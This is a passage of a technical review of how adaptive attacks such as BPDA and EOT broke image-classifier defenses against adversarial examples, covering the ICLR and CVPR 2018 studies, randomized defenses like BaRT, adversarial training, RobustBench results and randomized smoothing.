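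The method came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted to make an object that would fool a classifier from any angle, and treated viewpoint, lighting and camera noise as random transformations. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labeled it a turtle in 2. An attack that works across that much variation is likely to work despite small changes in size and position.

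In the 2018 study, EOT reduced the accuracy of Xie's defense from 32.8% to 0%. Athalye and colleagues also made the classifier output a label they had chosen in advance, with a 100% success rate. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong on all ten runs, and they limited perturbations to 0.031, less than the 10/255 (about 0.039) at which Xie's team had measured 32.8%. They concluded that the earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 fixed patterns.

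Breaking Guo's transformations required a mixture of methods. EOT alone defeated random cropping and rescaling. BPDA with the identity function defeated bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression. Total variance minimization and image quilting are random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined EOT and BPDA. Even the strongest defense, which had kept over 60% accuracy in the original tests, fell to 0% under the smallest budget Guo's team had considered.

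This refutes the argument that missing gradients and randomness would stop an attacker who knew about the transformation. It is consistent with Guo's measurements, which involved attackers who didn't. After talking to the defense's designers, Athalye and colleagues note that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't fully know the exact process. JPEG also fails to protect newer classifiers. *DRIFT* (2025) tested it with BPDA and EOT on four networks, including two vision transformers, a newer type of design. Accuracy on clean pictures ranged from 45% to 81%, but fell to 0% under attack on all four networks.

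Combining the methods can take a lot of computation, because every step of the attack needs several runs of the full defense. One of the tests in *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses 200 BPDA steps with 20 random runs at each, or 4,000 runs of the defense for one attack on one picture. But as Athalye and colleagues argue, a defense that takes ten seconds to attack isn't more robust than one that takes one second just because the attack is slower.

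### Vanishing gradients and reparameterization

Some defenses clean a picture through a long series of calculations, each using the result of the one before. An attacker can in principle "unroll" the series and compute a gradient through all of it, but the backward pass multiplies the slopes of all the steps together. Over 200 steps, a gradient that shrinks by 10% at each step falls to less than a billionth of its original size, while one that grows by 10% at each step reaches almost 200 million times its original size.

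PixelDefend has this problem. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, introduced it as the first of a family of methods they called purification, in which a generative model rebuilds the input as a clean picture. They used a PixelCNN, a network that learns how probable each pixel value is given the values before it. Trained on clean pictures, it gave adversarial examples much lower probabilities than clean images. PixelDefend therefore looks for the most probable picture X\* near the input X:

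maximize p(X\*)  subject to  ‖X\* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend.

PixelDefend's definition requires its output g(x) to stay close to the input x. For CIFAR-10, each value could change by at most ε_defend = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. An exact search for the most probable image within that range would take far too long, so PixelDefend goes through the image one value at a time and picks the most probable value allowed.

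Against attacks that targeted only the classifier, with a budget of 8, PixelDefend raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0% to 46%. Song's team also tried to attack the whole system by unrolling the purification, but the gradients vanished. After about ten hours, the attack had produced 100 "adversarial" images identical to the originals. The team took this as one piece of evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find. But an attack that returns its input unchanged hasn't searched for adversarial examples, so its failure is almost no evidence about the defense.

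The PixelDefend paper also promised to release its code and welcomed attacks on it. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the defense's unrolled computation, and reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

Reparameterization is another way around a long computation. Suppose g moves every input to a nearby picture in some restricted set, such as the pictures that a generative model can produce. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs are already in that set, so that

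g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

The attacker then writes the picture as x = h(z) and searches over z instead of x. The defense g leaves any picture of this form unchanged, so the attacker can compute gradients through f(h(z)) and ignore the long computation in g.

Defense-GAN uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. For each input x, the defense searches for the z that minimizes ‖G(z) − x‖² and gives G(z) to the classifier. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. Samangouei and colleagues argued that this search made the defense resistant to gradient attacks, because an attacker would have to unroll all its steps.

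Using h = G, the attack minimizes

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)).

The first term keeps the picture close to the original, the second is low when the classifier gives a wrong label, and c sets the balance between them. On MNIST, this search always succeeded and took less than a minute per picture. The average change was only 1.46 times as large as the one needed to fool an unprotected classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these pictures unchanged, so its robust accuracy would be 0%.

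The real Defense-GAN stops its search after a fixed number of steps and usually ends at a slightly different picture, even when the generator could reproduce the input exactly. That small difference was enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then turned to BPDA, which reduced accuracy only to 55%. The remaining robustness comes from errors in the search, not from the idea behind the defense, and a better attack might remove it. Athalye and colleagues later listed Defense-GAN among the challenges for other attackers. Every successful attack on a real defense in their study used something other than reparameterization.

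### The ICLR 2018 results

These attacks were part of a study of defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Of the thirteen defense papers accepted, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker without offering a mathematical proof, so they could not have chosen only easy targets.

| Defense | Obfuscated gradient | Dataset | Originally reported | After the new attacks |
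|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Guo's transformations | Shattered, stochastic | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
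| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 92–99% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The figures are robust accuracies for each defense without added adversarial training. They are not comparable between rows because the datasets and budgets differ. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. By the study's own count, the new attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. The two defenses that held up train the classifier on attacks and do not hide its gradients.

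Two of the broken methods are not input transformations. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network while it runs. Its designers had tested it with single-step attacks that used a gradient from one random run. An attack that averaged ten gradients at each step broke it. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how far an input lies from its neighbors. Ma and colleagues had proposed it for studying and detecting adversarial examples, not as a full defense. A detector based on it passed 97% of high-confidence adversarial examples as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. The attack made no use of the detector and only searched for examples that the classifier mislabeled with more confidence.

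The results are reliable measurements of these particular defenses. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original claims using the original, weaker attacks, and they kept to the perturbation budgets set in the original papers. They then showed their results to the defenses' designers and published their code. The study won a best paper award at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning.

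### Five signs of obfuscated gradients

A researcher may not realize that a defense is hiding gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of this in a defense's test results. In each, an attack does worse than one it should at least match. When that happens, the stronger attack is not working properly, so its failure is not evidence that the defense works.

1. **One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** An iterative attack can correct its course after each step, so if it does worse than a single step, it has probably become stuck. In the 21-pattern test by Xie and colleagues, one-step FGSM left 32.8% accuracy and the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack left 62.9%. The comparison is imperfect, because FGSM uses its full budget while Carlini–Wagner looks for the smallest change that works.
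2. **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** A white-box attacker can run any attack that a black-box attacker can. Yet one classifier protected by Defense-GAN kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM and only 93.1% when Samangouei and colleagues computed the same attack on a substitute network.
3. **Unlimited attacks do not always succeed.** An attacker with no budget can replace the picture with one from another category, so success should reach 100%. The Carlini–Wagner attack in the original Defense-GAN tests had no limit on the size of the change, but it fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time.
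4. **Random guessing finds examples that gradient attacks miss.** The gradient should lead to adversarial examples much faster than chance. If a tester tries 100,000 or more random points within the budget and finds one where PGD found none, the gradient is pointing the wrong way.
5. **A larger budget does not help the attacker.** A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy should fall as it grows. Song and colleagues tested a network trained on one-step attacks, and its accuracy under FGSM rose from 88% at a budget of 2 to 91% at 8 and 16. An iterative attack reduced the same network to 24%, 7% and 0%.

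Under white-box FGSM, Defense-GAN's accuracy rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200, which Samangouei and colleagues interpreted as greater robustness. But in their black-box test, accuracy fell once the search passed a certain length, because the search started to reproduce the attacker's changes along with the picture. The white-box improvement therefore probably came from gradients that were harder to compute.

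A test that shows none of these warning signs can still be unreliable. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to use it as a checklist for proving that a defense did not depend on hidden gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presented Parametric Noise Injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and shows none of the five signs.

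At a budget of 4/255 on 100 ImageNet categories, the network without noise had 50.9% accuracy under PGD. Adding one version of the noise raised this to 60.6%. When Popovic's team averaged 25 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. They recommended adding EOT to the checklist but noted that it might still miss some cases.

Some researchers still cite the absence of signs of gradient masking as evidence that a defense is robust. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) describes a defense for malware detectors. Black-box attacks succeeded on 19% to 24% of attempts and gradient attacks on 31% to 37%, and the paper presents this consistency as evidence of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". Its BPDA and EOT attack succeeded 31.5% of the time, no better than the ordinary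 gradient attacks. But that attack was limited to 50 queries, while Athalye's team had used between 100 and 10,000 steps, so it may have stopped too early.

### Two denoisers at CVPR 2018

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) soon showed that the same attacks worked on two defenses accepted at that year's Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Both defenses try to remove the attacker's changes from ImageNet pictures before classification. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, which is half the usual limit and stricter than the limits in the original papers.

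Pixel Deflection, by Prakash and colleagues, replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbors and then smooths out the resulting noise. The replacement step has no useful gradient, so Athalye and Carlini applied BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0%. For 97% of pictures, the attack also made the classifier output a preselected label on at least nine runs out of ten.

The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser by Liao and colleagues cleans the picture with a trained neural network. It has no randomness and no step that blocks the gradient, so the attackers needed neither BPDA nor EOT. They ran standard PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy again fell to 0%, and the classifier output the attackers' chosen label every time.

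So hidden gradients can't explain why the second defense had looked strong. Liao's team had computed its attacks on the classifier alone and acknowledged that they were "oblivious", meaning that the attacker doesn't know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner had introduced that category in 2017 to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak attacker. Athalye and Carlini objected to treating resistance to oblivious attacks as evidence of security, since many earlier defenses had passed the same kind of test.

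## 2019 to 2022: weak adaptive tests and the limits of randomness

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but they still broke all thirteen defenses in their study. Some designers responded to the attacks of 2018 by making their defenses more random.

### How adaptive tests went wrong

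Tramèr's team picked thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them. The designers of twelve confirmed the results. For each defense, the team read the paper and the code, guessed why the original attack might have failed, and built a new attack that was usually simpler than the original.

Many designers had tested their defenses with attacks that broke earlier ones, without adjusting those attacks to the new defenses. Because such an attack was adapted to a different defense, running it unchanged is equivalent to using a known attack from a static test set.

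In other cases, the attack used the wrong loss. An attack works well only if raising its loss brings it closer to success. One defense combined a classifier with a separate detector for each category. If the classifier labeled a picture "cat", the "cat" detector had to accept it. The designers' attack first made the classifier choose a wrong label and then raised the score of whichever wrong category's detector was highest. It might therefore use its perturbation budget to raise the "horse" detector's score while the classifier labeled the picture "cat".

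Tramèr's team initially expected this defense to hold. They replaced the attack with one that chose a wrong category, pushed the classifier toward it, and then raised only that category's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong category and kept the best result. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean pictures, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%.

Some tests still left out part of the defense, as most had in 2016 and 2017. One defense compressed each picture to its strongest wave patterns, rebuilt it and classified the result. Its designers computed their attacks on the classifier alone. Every step of the compression had a usable gradient, so Tramèr's team ran an existing attack through the compression and classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels in a handwritten digit, compared with about 15 for an undefended classifier.

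Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any automatic tool could replace hand-designed attacks, because for any attack someone can build a weak defense that stops it. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was the best such tool at the time. Its developers had tested it on four of the same defenses. On two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely.

### ME-Net

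*ME-Net* (2019) describes an input transformation that deletes pixels at random and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which treats the image as a table of numbers and reconstructs the missing entries from broad patterns in the rest. The designers trained the classifier on many such reconstructions and reported better robustness than earlier defenses under strong black-box and white-box attacks.

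Tramèr's team thought ME-Net's approach was too similar to defenses that attackers had already broken, such as Guo and colleagues' total variance minimization, which also drops random pixels. But ME-Net's designers had tested it much more thoroughly, so the team wanted to know why those tests had not revealed a weakness.

The main test used PGD with BPDA, treating the whole transformation as the identity on the backward pass. It restarted from several random points but computed each gradient from a single random choice of deleted pixels. The designers also tried two attacks of their own. One computed a change for the reconstructed picture and applied it to the original, and the other restricted the gradient to broad patterns in the picture. Both were much weaker than plain BPDA, so they added little evidence for the defense.

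Tramèr's team first reproduced the main test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 200 steps. The standard version of ME-Net had 35% robust accuracy and the adversarially trained version had 50%, in line with the original results. When the team added EOT, with 40 random deletions at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%, respectively.

The same type of network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it weaker, probably because the designers trained it against the attack without averaging, which was too weak to find the worst cases.

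The team then looked into why the standard version kept 15% and found that the reconstruction was often far from the original picture and looked much like the picture with its pixels still missing. This weakened the case for using the identity as a stand-in, so they tried applying BPDA only to the reconstruction step and computing exact gradients through the deletion, but this worked slightly worse.

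Next, they attacked the classifier without the transformation and could not get its accuracy below 10%, although an ordinary classifier falls to about zero at this budget. Training on damaged pictures had made the network a little more robust, which probably explains most of the remaining 15% accuracy. The same attack reduced a second version of ME-Net, which used a slower reconstruction method, to 13% accuracy.

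EOT also gave the attacker 40 gradients per step instead of one, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of extra computation.

### BaRT's 25 transformations

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, proposed combining many weak defenses into a strong one. Their defense, BaRT, uses 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, added noise, swirling, zooming and color changes. For each picture, it picks several at random and applies them in random order, each at a random strength.

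NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a post written with the defense's designers, explains that the designers could defeat each of the 25 transformations on its own. They expected the combination to be much harder to defeat, because a single change to the picture would have to work against every possible sequence of transformations. They attacked the combination with EOT and BPDA, training neural networks to imitate the transformations on the backward pass.

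| Network on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defense | 76% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% |

The designers described this as a 24-fold improvement on earlier work (36% divided by 1.5%). Targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations. The designers also argued, as cryptographers do, that attacks require a lot of computation. Running all their attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX machines, each of which holds several processors.

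Carlini and colleagues warned in the same year that an exponentially large number of random choices may not make a defense exponentially harder to attack. A change to the input that works under a moderate number of those choices often works under the rest. They advised testers to fix the random choices first, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness. If an attack fails even without randomness, the attack is probably faulty.

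It took three years for anyone to break BaRT. For *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) had to rebuild the defense because its designers could not release their code. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. All the attacks below used 40 steps of PGD with EOT and differed only in how they obtained the gradient.

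| Gradient used by the attack | Robust accuracy, 26 transformations | Robust accuracy, the 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Mostly neural-network imitations, as in the original test | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients wherever they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The original attack approximated many gradients that it could have computed exactly. Its approximations also worked less well than ignoring the transformations on the backward pass. Each network trained to imitate a transformation could use only pixels within about 11 positions of the one it was producing, so it couldn't reproduce a crop that moves pixels much farther across an image 224 pixels wide. The designers had also trained these networks on unaltered images, while the attack applied them to images that earlier transformations had changed.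 With several transformations in a row, one bad approximation could spoil the whole gradient.

The last row also suggests that the non-differentiable transformations added almost nothing to BaRT's robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues recommended leaving such transformations out of future defenses, because they make tests less reliable.

They then tried to build the best defense of this kind that they could. It used only differentiable transformations, from a pool of 33, and an automatic search chose how strong and how frequent each one should be. Against it they developed an attack that raises

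maxⱼ≠ᵧ Fⱼ − Fᵧ.

Fⱼ is the network's raw score for category j, averaged over several random draws of the transformations, and y is the true category. Ordinary EOT instead averages the losses from separate draws, and its gradients varied more from draw to draw. The attack also used momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, and gave more weight to the gradient along certain paths through the network.

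| Attack on the tuned defense | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| PGD with ordinary EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

These figures are accuracies under attack, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks, and the new attack did best on both datasets. On Imagenette, a tester who used ordinary EOT would have reported 70.8% for a defense whose robust accuracy was at most 6.3%. AutoAttack did even worse than ordinary EOT, partly because its attacks usually stop once the classifier makes a mistake. Against a randomized defense, a single mistake may be luck, and the classifier may label the same picture correctly on the next run.

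Sitawarin's team attribute the difference to noise in the gradients. For a smooth, convex problem, the error after T steps is in theory roughly 1/T + s/√T, where s measures how much the gradient varies between draws. Halving s shrinks the second term as much as quadrupling the number of steps. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, but in the experiments the attacks with steadier gradients were also more successful. Even the new attack needed more than a thousand steps before its results leveled off.

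The 6.3% figure is for the tuned defense; the lowest figure for BaRT was 25.2%. At the same budget on Imagenette, an adversarially trained network scored 37.1%. Adding adversarial training to the tuned defense raised its 6.3% only to 8.7% on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 41.3%, below the 45.3% for adversarial training alone.

### Breaking random defenses without EOT

BaRT's designers had assumed that earlier defenses failed because they were not random enough. In 2022, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found some support for this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They attacked five defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT or similar averaging, this time using a single gradient at each step.

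| Defense | Averaged attack: steps × gradients per step | New attack: steps | Step size in the new attack | Success of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 1,000 | 100 times smaller | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 | Unchanged | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 500 | Unchanged | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 | About 25 times smaller | 98.4% |
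| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | Half | 96.1% |

The averaged attacks had all succeeded 100% of the time. The new attacks broke two of the defenses with the same step size, and one of these attacks needed fewer steps than before. The attack on random cropping needed smaller steps, and the attacks on the last two defenses needed more steps and smaller ones. None of the new attacks used more gradients in total than the attack it replaced.

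Only the first two defenses are input transformations. k-Winners-Take-All is deterministic and keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes the gradient change abruptly. Tramèr's team smoothed the gradient by averaging it over random points near the picture. The detector, also from Tramèr's study, adds noise to a picture and flags it if the classifier's scores shift too much.

An attack with many steps already does some averaging, because the defense makes a new random choice at each step. Suppose that, for one value in the picture, the gradient is positive for 60% of the random choices and negative for the rest. If the positive and negative slopes are about equally steep, EOT with enough draws would give a positive average gradient, so the attacker would raise the value. If the attacker instead uses one draw per step and moves the value by 0.1 each time on the 0 to 255 scale,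 then over 400 steps about 240 will raise the value and 160 will lower it. The net rise is 8, which is the entire usual budget.

This works only if the steps are small, because the picture then hardly changes between steps and successive gradients are like repeated draws at the same point. If each step were 16 units, the width of the whole allowed range, the last draw alone would decide the final value, and it would be wrong 40% of the time.

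EOT still helps when a defense is random enough. Gao's team tested a network protected by randomized smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. Using 1,000 gradients in total, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten gradients at each of 100 steps, and 34.8% of the time with one gradient at each of 1,000 steps.

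These results change the explanation for some of the 2018 breaks. An ordinary PGD attack run through the defense would have broken random resizing. Gao and colleagues advise attackers to tune a standard attack before adding complexity, because this shows how weak an attacker can be and still succeed.

### The trade-off between robustness and invariance

More randomness creates a different problem for the defender. A classifier that has never seen heavily transformed pictures labels them badly, so designers retrain it on transformed ones. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining undoes the defense. They call a classifier F invariant to a random transformation t if

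F(t(x)) = F(x)  for every input x and every random choice of t.

A perfectly invariant classifier gives the same label with or without the transformation, so an attack that works without the transformation also works with it. In a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, the same researchers describe the retraining as teaching the model to ignore the preprocessing altogether.

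They illustrate this with a simple classification problem. Each input is a single number x with a label y of −1 or +1, and the two labels are equally common. The inputs for each label follow a normal distribution centered on that label, with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier answers +1 when x is above 0 and −1 when it is below. The attacker can move x by up to ε toward the wrong side.

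Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Without an attack, the classifier is right on Φ(1) = 0.84 of inputs. To survive an attack of ε = 0.5, an input must lie on the correct side of the boundary and more than 0.5 away from it, and Φ(0.5) = 0.69 of inputs do. Gao's team define robust accuracy as the inputs that survive as a share of those the classifier gets right without an attack, which here is 0.69/0.84 = 0.82.

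The defense adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ = 1. This moves the centers of the two distributions to 0 and 2 and raises their standard deviation to √2. The classifier still uses 0 as its boundary, so it now gets half of the inputs labeled −1 wrong. Writing Φ′(z) for Φ(z/√2), its clean accuracy is

½ · (Φ′(0) + Φ′(2)) = ½ · (0.50 + 0.92) = 0.71,

and the share that is right both before and after the attack is

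½ · (Φ′(−0.5) + Φ′(1.5)) = ½ · (0.36 + 0.86) = 0.61.

Robust accuracy rises to 0.61/0.71 = 0.86, and the defense appears to work.

Retraining then moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the new centers. Clean accuracy recovers to Φ′(1) = 0.76, and Φ′(0.5) = 0.64 of inputs survive the attack, so robust accuracy drops to 0.64/0.76 = 0.84. Finally, the defender classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a majority vote. The noise cancels out, so the vote is +1 exactly when x is above 0, as in the original classifier.

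| Stage | Clean accuracy | Right before and after the attack, share of all inputs | Robust accuracy as Gao's team define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Noise, no retraining | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Noise and retraining | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Noise, retraining and majority vote | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

The third column shows that the noise protected no additional inputs. It lowered the share that survived the attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by a larger proportion, so the ratio of the two rose. Measured over all inputs, as most robust accuracies in this literature are, the defense made the classifier worse at every stage until the majority vote restored it. This fits the view of Gao and colleagues that such defenses appear robust because of the errors they introduce.

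*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* proves that robust accuracy strictly falls as the classifier becomes more invariant. According to the paper's appendix, the proof covers a one-dimensional problem with noise of mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a budget of ε = 1. In this problem, the classifier can gain invariance only by moving its boundary toward 1 and then taking a majority vote over many copies.

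At that budget, exactly half of all inputs survive the attack wherever the boundary is. Robust accuracy is therefore 0.5 divided by clean accuracy, so it must fall as clean accuracy rises. The theorem is correct, but it follows from the choice of measure and is little evidence of how a deep network would behave.

The evidence about real networks comes from experiments on images. Gao's team applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to Imagenette pictures and attacked the classifier before and after retraining. Retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded on nearly every picture. Much of the robustness disappeared before clean accuracy recovered, so stopping the retraining early wouldn't have preserved both. Testing all 25 transformations was impractical, but the failure of Sitawarin's tuned defense suggests a larger pool would not have helped much.

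Their results with added noise fit the model less well. They ran targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, again before and after training on noisy pictures.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% → 83.6% | 52.1% → 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% → 77.9% | 1.1% → 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% → 71.1% | 0.0% → 18.1% |
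| 1.00 | 10.1% → 56.7% | 0.0% → 12.3% |

At every noise level, attacks succeeded more often after training, as the one-dimensional model predicts. But before training, the networks were close to guessing among ten categories, so their resistance to attack had no practical value. After training on the heavier noise, the attack still failed on most pictures, whereas in the one-dimensional model all the protection disappears. It failed partly because the attacks were targeted. Training on noise can also change much more in a deep network than the position of one boundary, and may make the network itself more robust, as training on damaged pictures did for ME-Net's classifier.

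### Repeated attempts

Gao and colleagues still see a use for random preprocessing against black-box attackers who can send only a few queries, because it makes the model's answers noisy and harder to learn from. But randomness becomes a weakness if the attacker can send the same input many times. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

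If a random defense labels a picture correctly with probability p on each attempt, it is correct on all N attempts with probability pᴺ. A defense that is right 95% of the time is right on all 20 of 20 attempts with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Tramèr's team had come across this problem in one of the thirteen defenses they tested, which mislabeled even unaltered handwritten digits on 5% to 10% of attempts. A defense whose random choices are fixed always gives the same answer for the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it.

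Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixing the random choices made three defenses easier to attack with full knowledge of the system. One defense adds noise and then removes it with an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural a picture looks. It stayed almost exactly as robust, and randomized smoothing did too when it used about five or more noisy copies. But the robustness of DiffPure, which cleans pictures with a diffusion model, fell from 88% to 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between only three fixed patterns restored it to 88%. The attack may therefore be weak, since it could not handle three known patterns.

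## 2018 to 2026: defenses that held, and what they guarantee

Two kinds of image defense have survived the attacks that broke input transformations. Adversarial training makes the network itself harder to fool, and later attacks have lowered its measured accuracy by only a few points. Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. The proof still holds with a denoiser in front of the classifier, an arrangement that attackers had broken many times.

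### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed every picture as harmfully as the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

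E is the average over pictures x with labels y, and δ is the attacker's change. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of pictures, then adjusts the network to label the altered pictures correctly.

If the program could solve the inner problem exactly, a very low loss would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network on those pictures. But PGD finds only one harmful change, and a worse one may exist. To see how likely that was, Mądry's team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at different altered pictures, but the losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This suggests, but does not prove, that PGD comes close to the worst that a gradient attack can do.

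Training on single-step FGSM attacks with a large budget gave no robustness against PGD. The network also has to be large enough, because small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label.

Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues. They concluded that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients, partly because Mądry's team had already checked for all the usual signs. An adversarially trained network also runs like an ordinary network, with no extra step for an attacker to approximate or average over.

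Athalye's team noted that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training only against ℓ∞ changes gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

### The best measured results

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack and also records when another attack lowers their accuracy further. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who run it, accept only defenses with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop, but make an exception for defenses with provable guarantees. These rules exclude most of the input transformations that attackers broke between 2017 and 2022, and they make the results of a standard set of attacks more reliable for the remaining defenses.

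*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) presents the top CIFAR-10 network, which correctly labels 93.68% of clean pictures and 73.71% under attack at a budget of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The leaderboard gives the network from Mądry's team 44.04% under attack, about three points below the 2018 measurement.

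MeanSparse, in second place, adds an operation inside an adversarially trained network. It seemed to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson's network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but attacks using BPDA reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy without MeanSparse. On an older network, robust accuracy seemed to rise from 71.07% to 72.08% but fell to 68.94% under these attacks. Even on a leaderboard with strict entry rules, an add-on can make attacks fail without making the network more robust.

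Much of the progress since 2018 has come from larger networks and more training pictures. Bartoldson's team used 300 million pictures made by generative models, and training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. From many smaller training runs, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use. They also showed people some of the attacked pictures and estimated that human accuracy is about 90% too, because roughly a tenth of the pictures no longer look like their original category. The human test was small and the prediction extrapolates a long way, but both suggest that 100% is the wrong target when attacks can change pictures this much.

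Robustness also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

### Randomized smoothing

Tests of adversarial training give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, whereas randomized smoothing gives a lower limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) built on earlier work by Lécuyer and others and proved the strongest possible form of this guarantee.

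The defense runs a base classifier f on many noisy copies of the input x and answers with the most common label:

g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is largest, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise η is drawn separately for each value in the picture, from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, a typical value moves by about 64 of the 255 units, far more than in the usual attacks.

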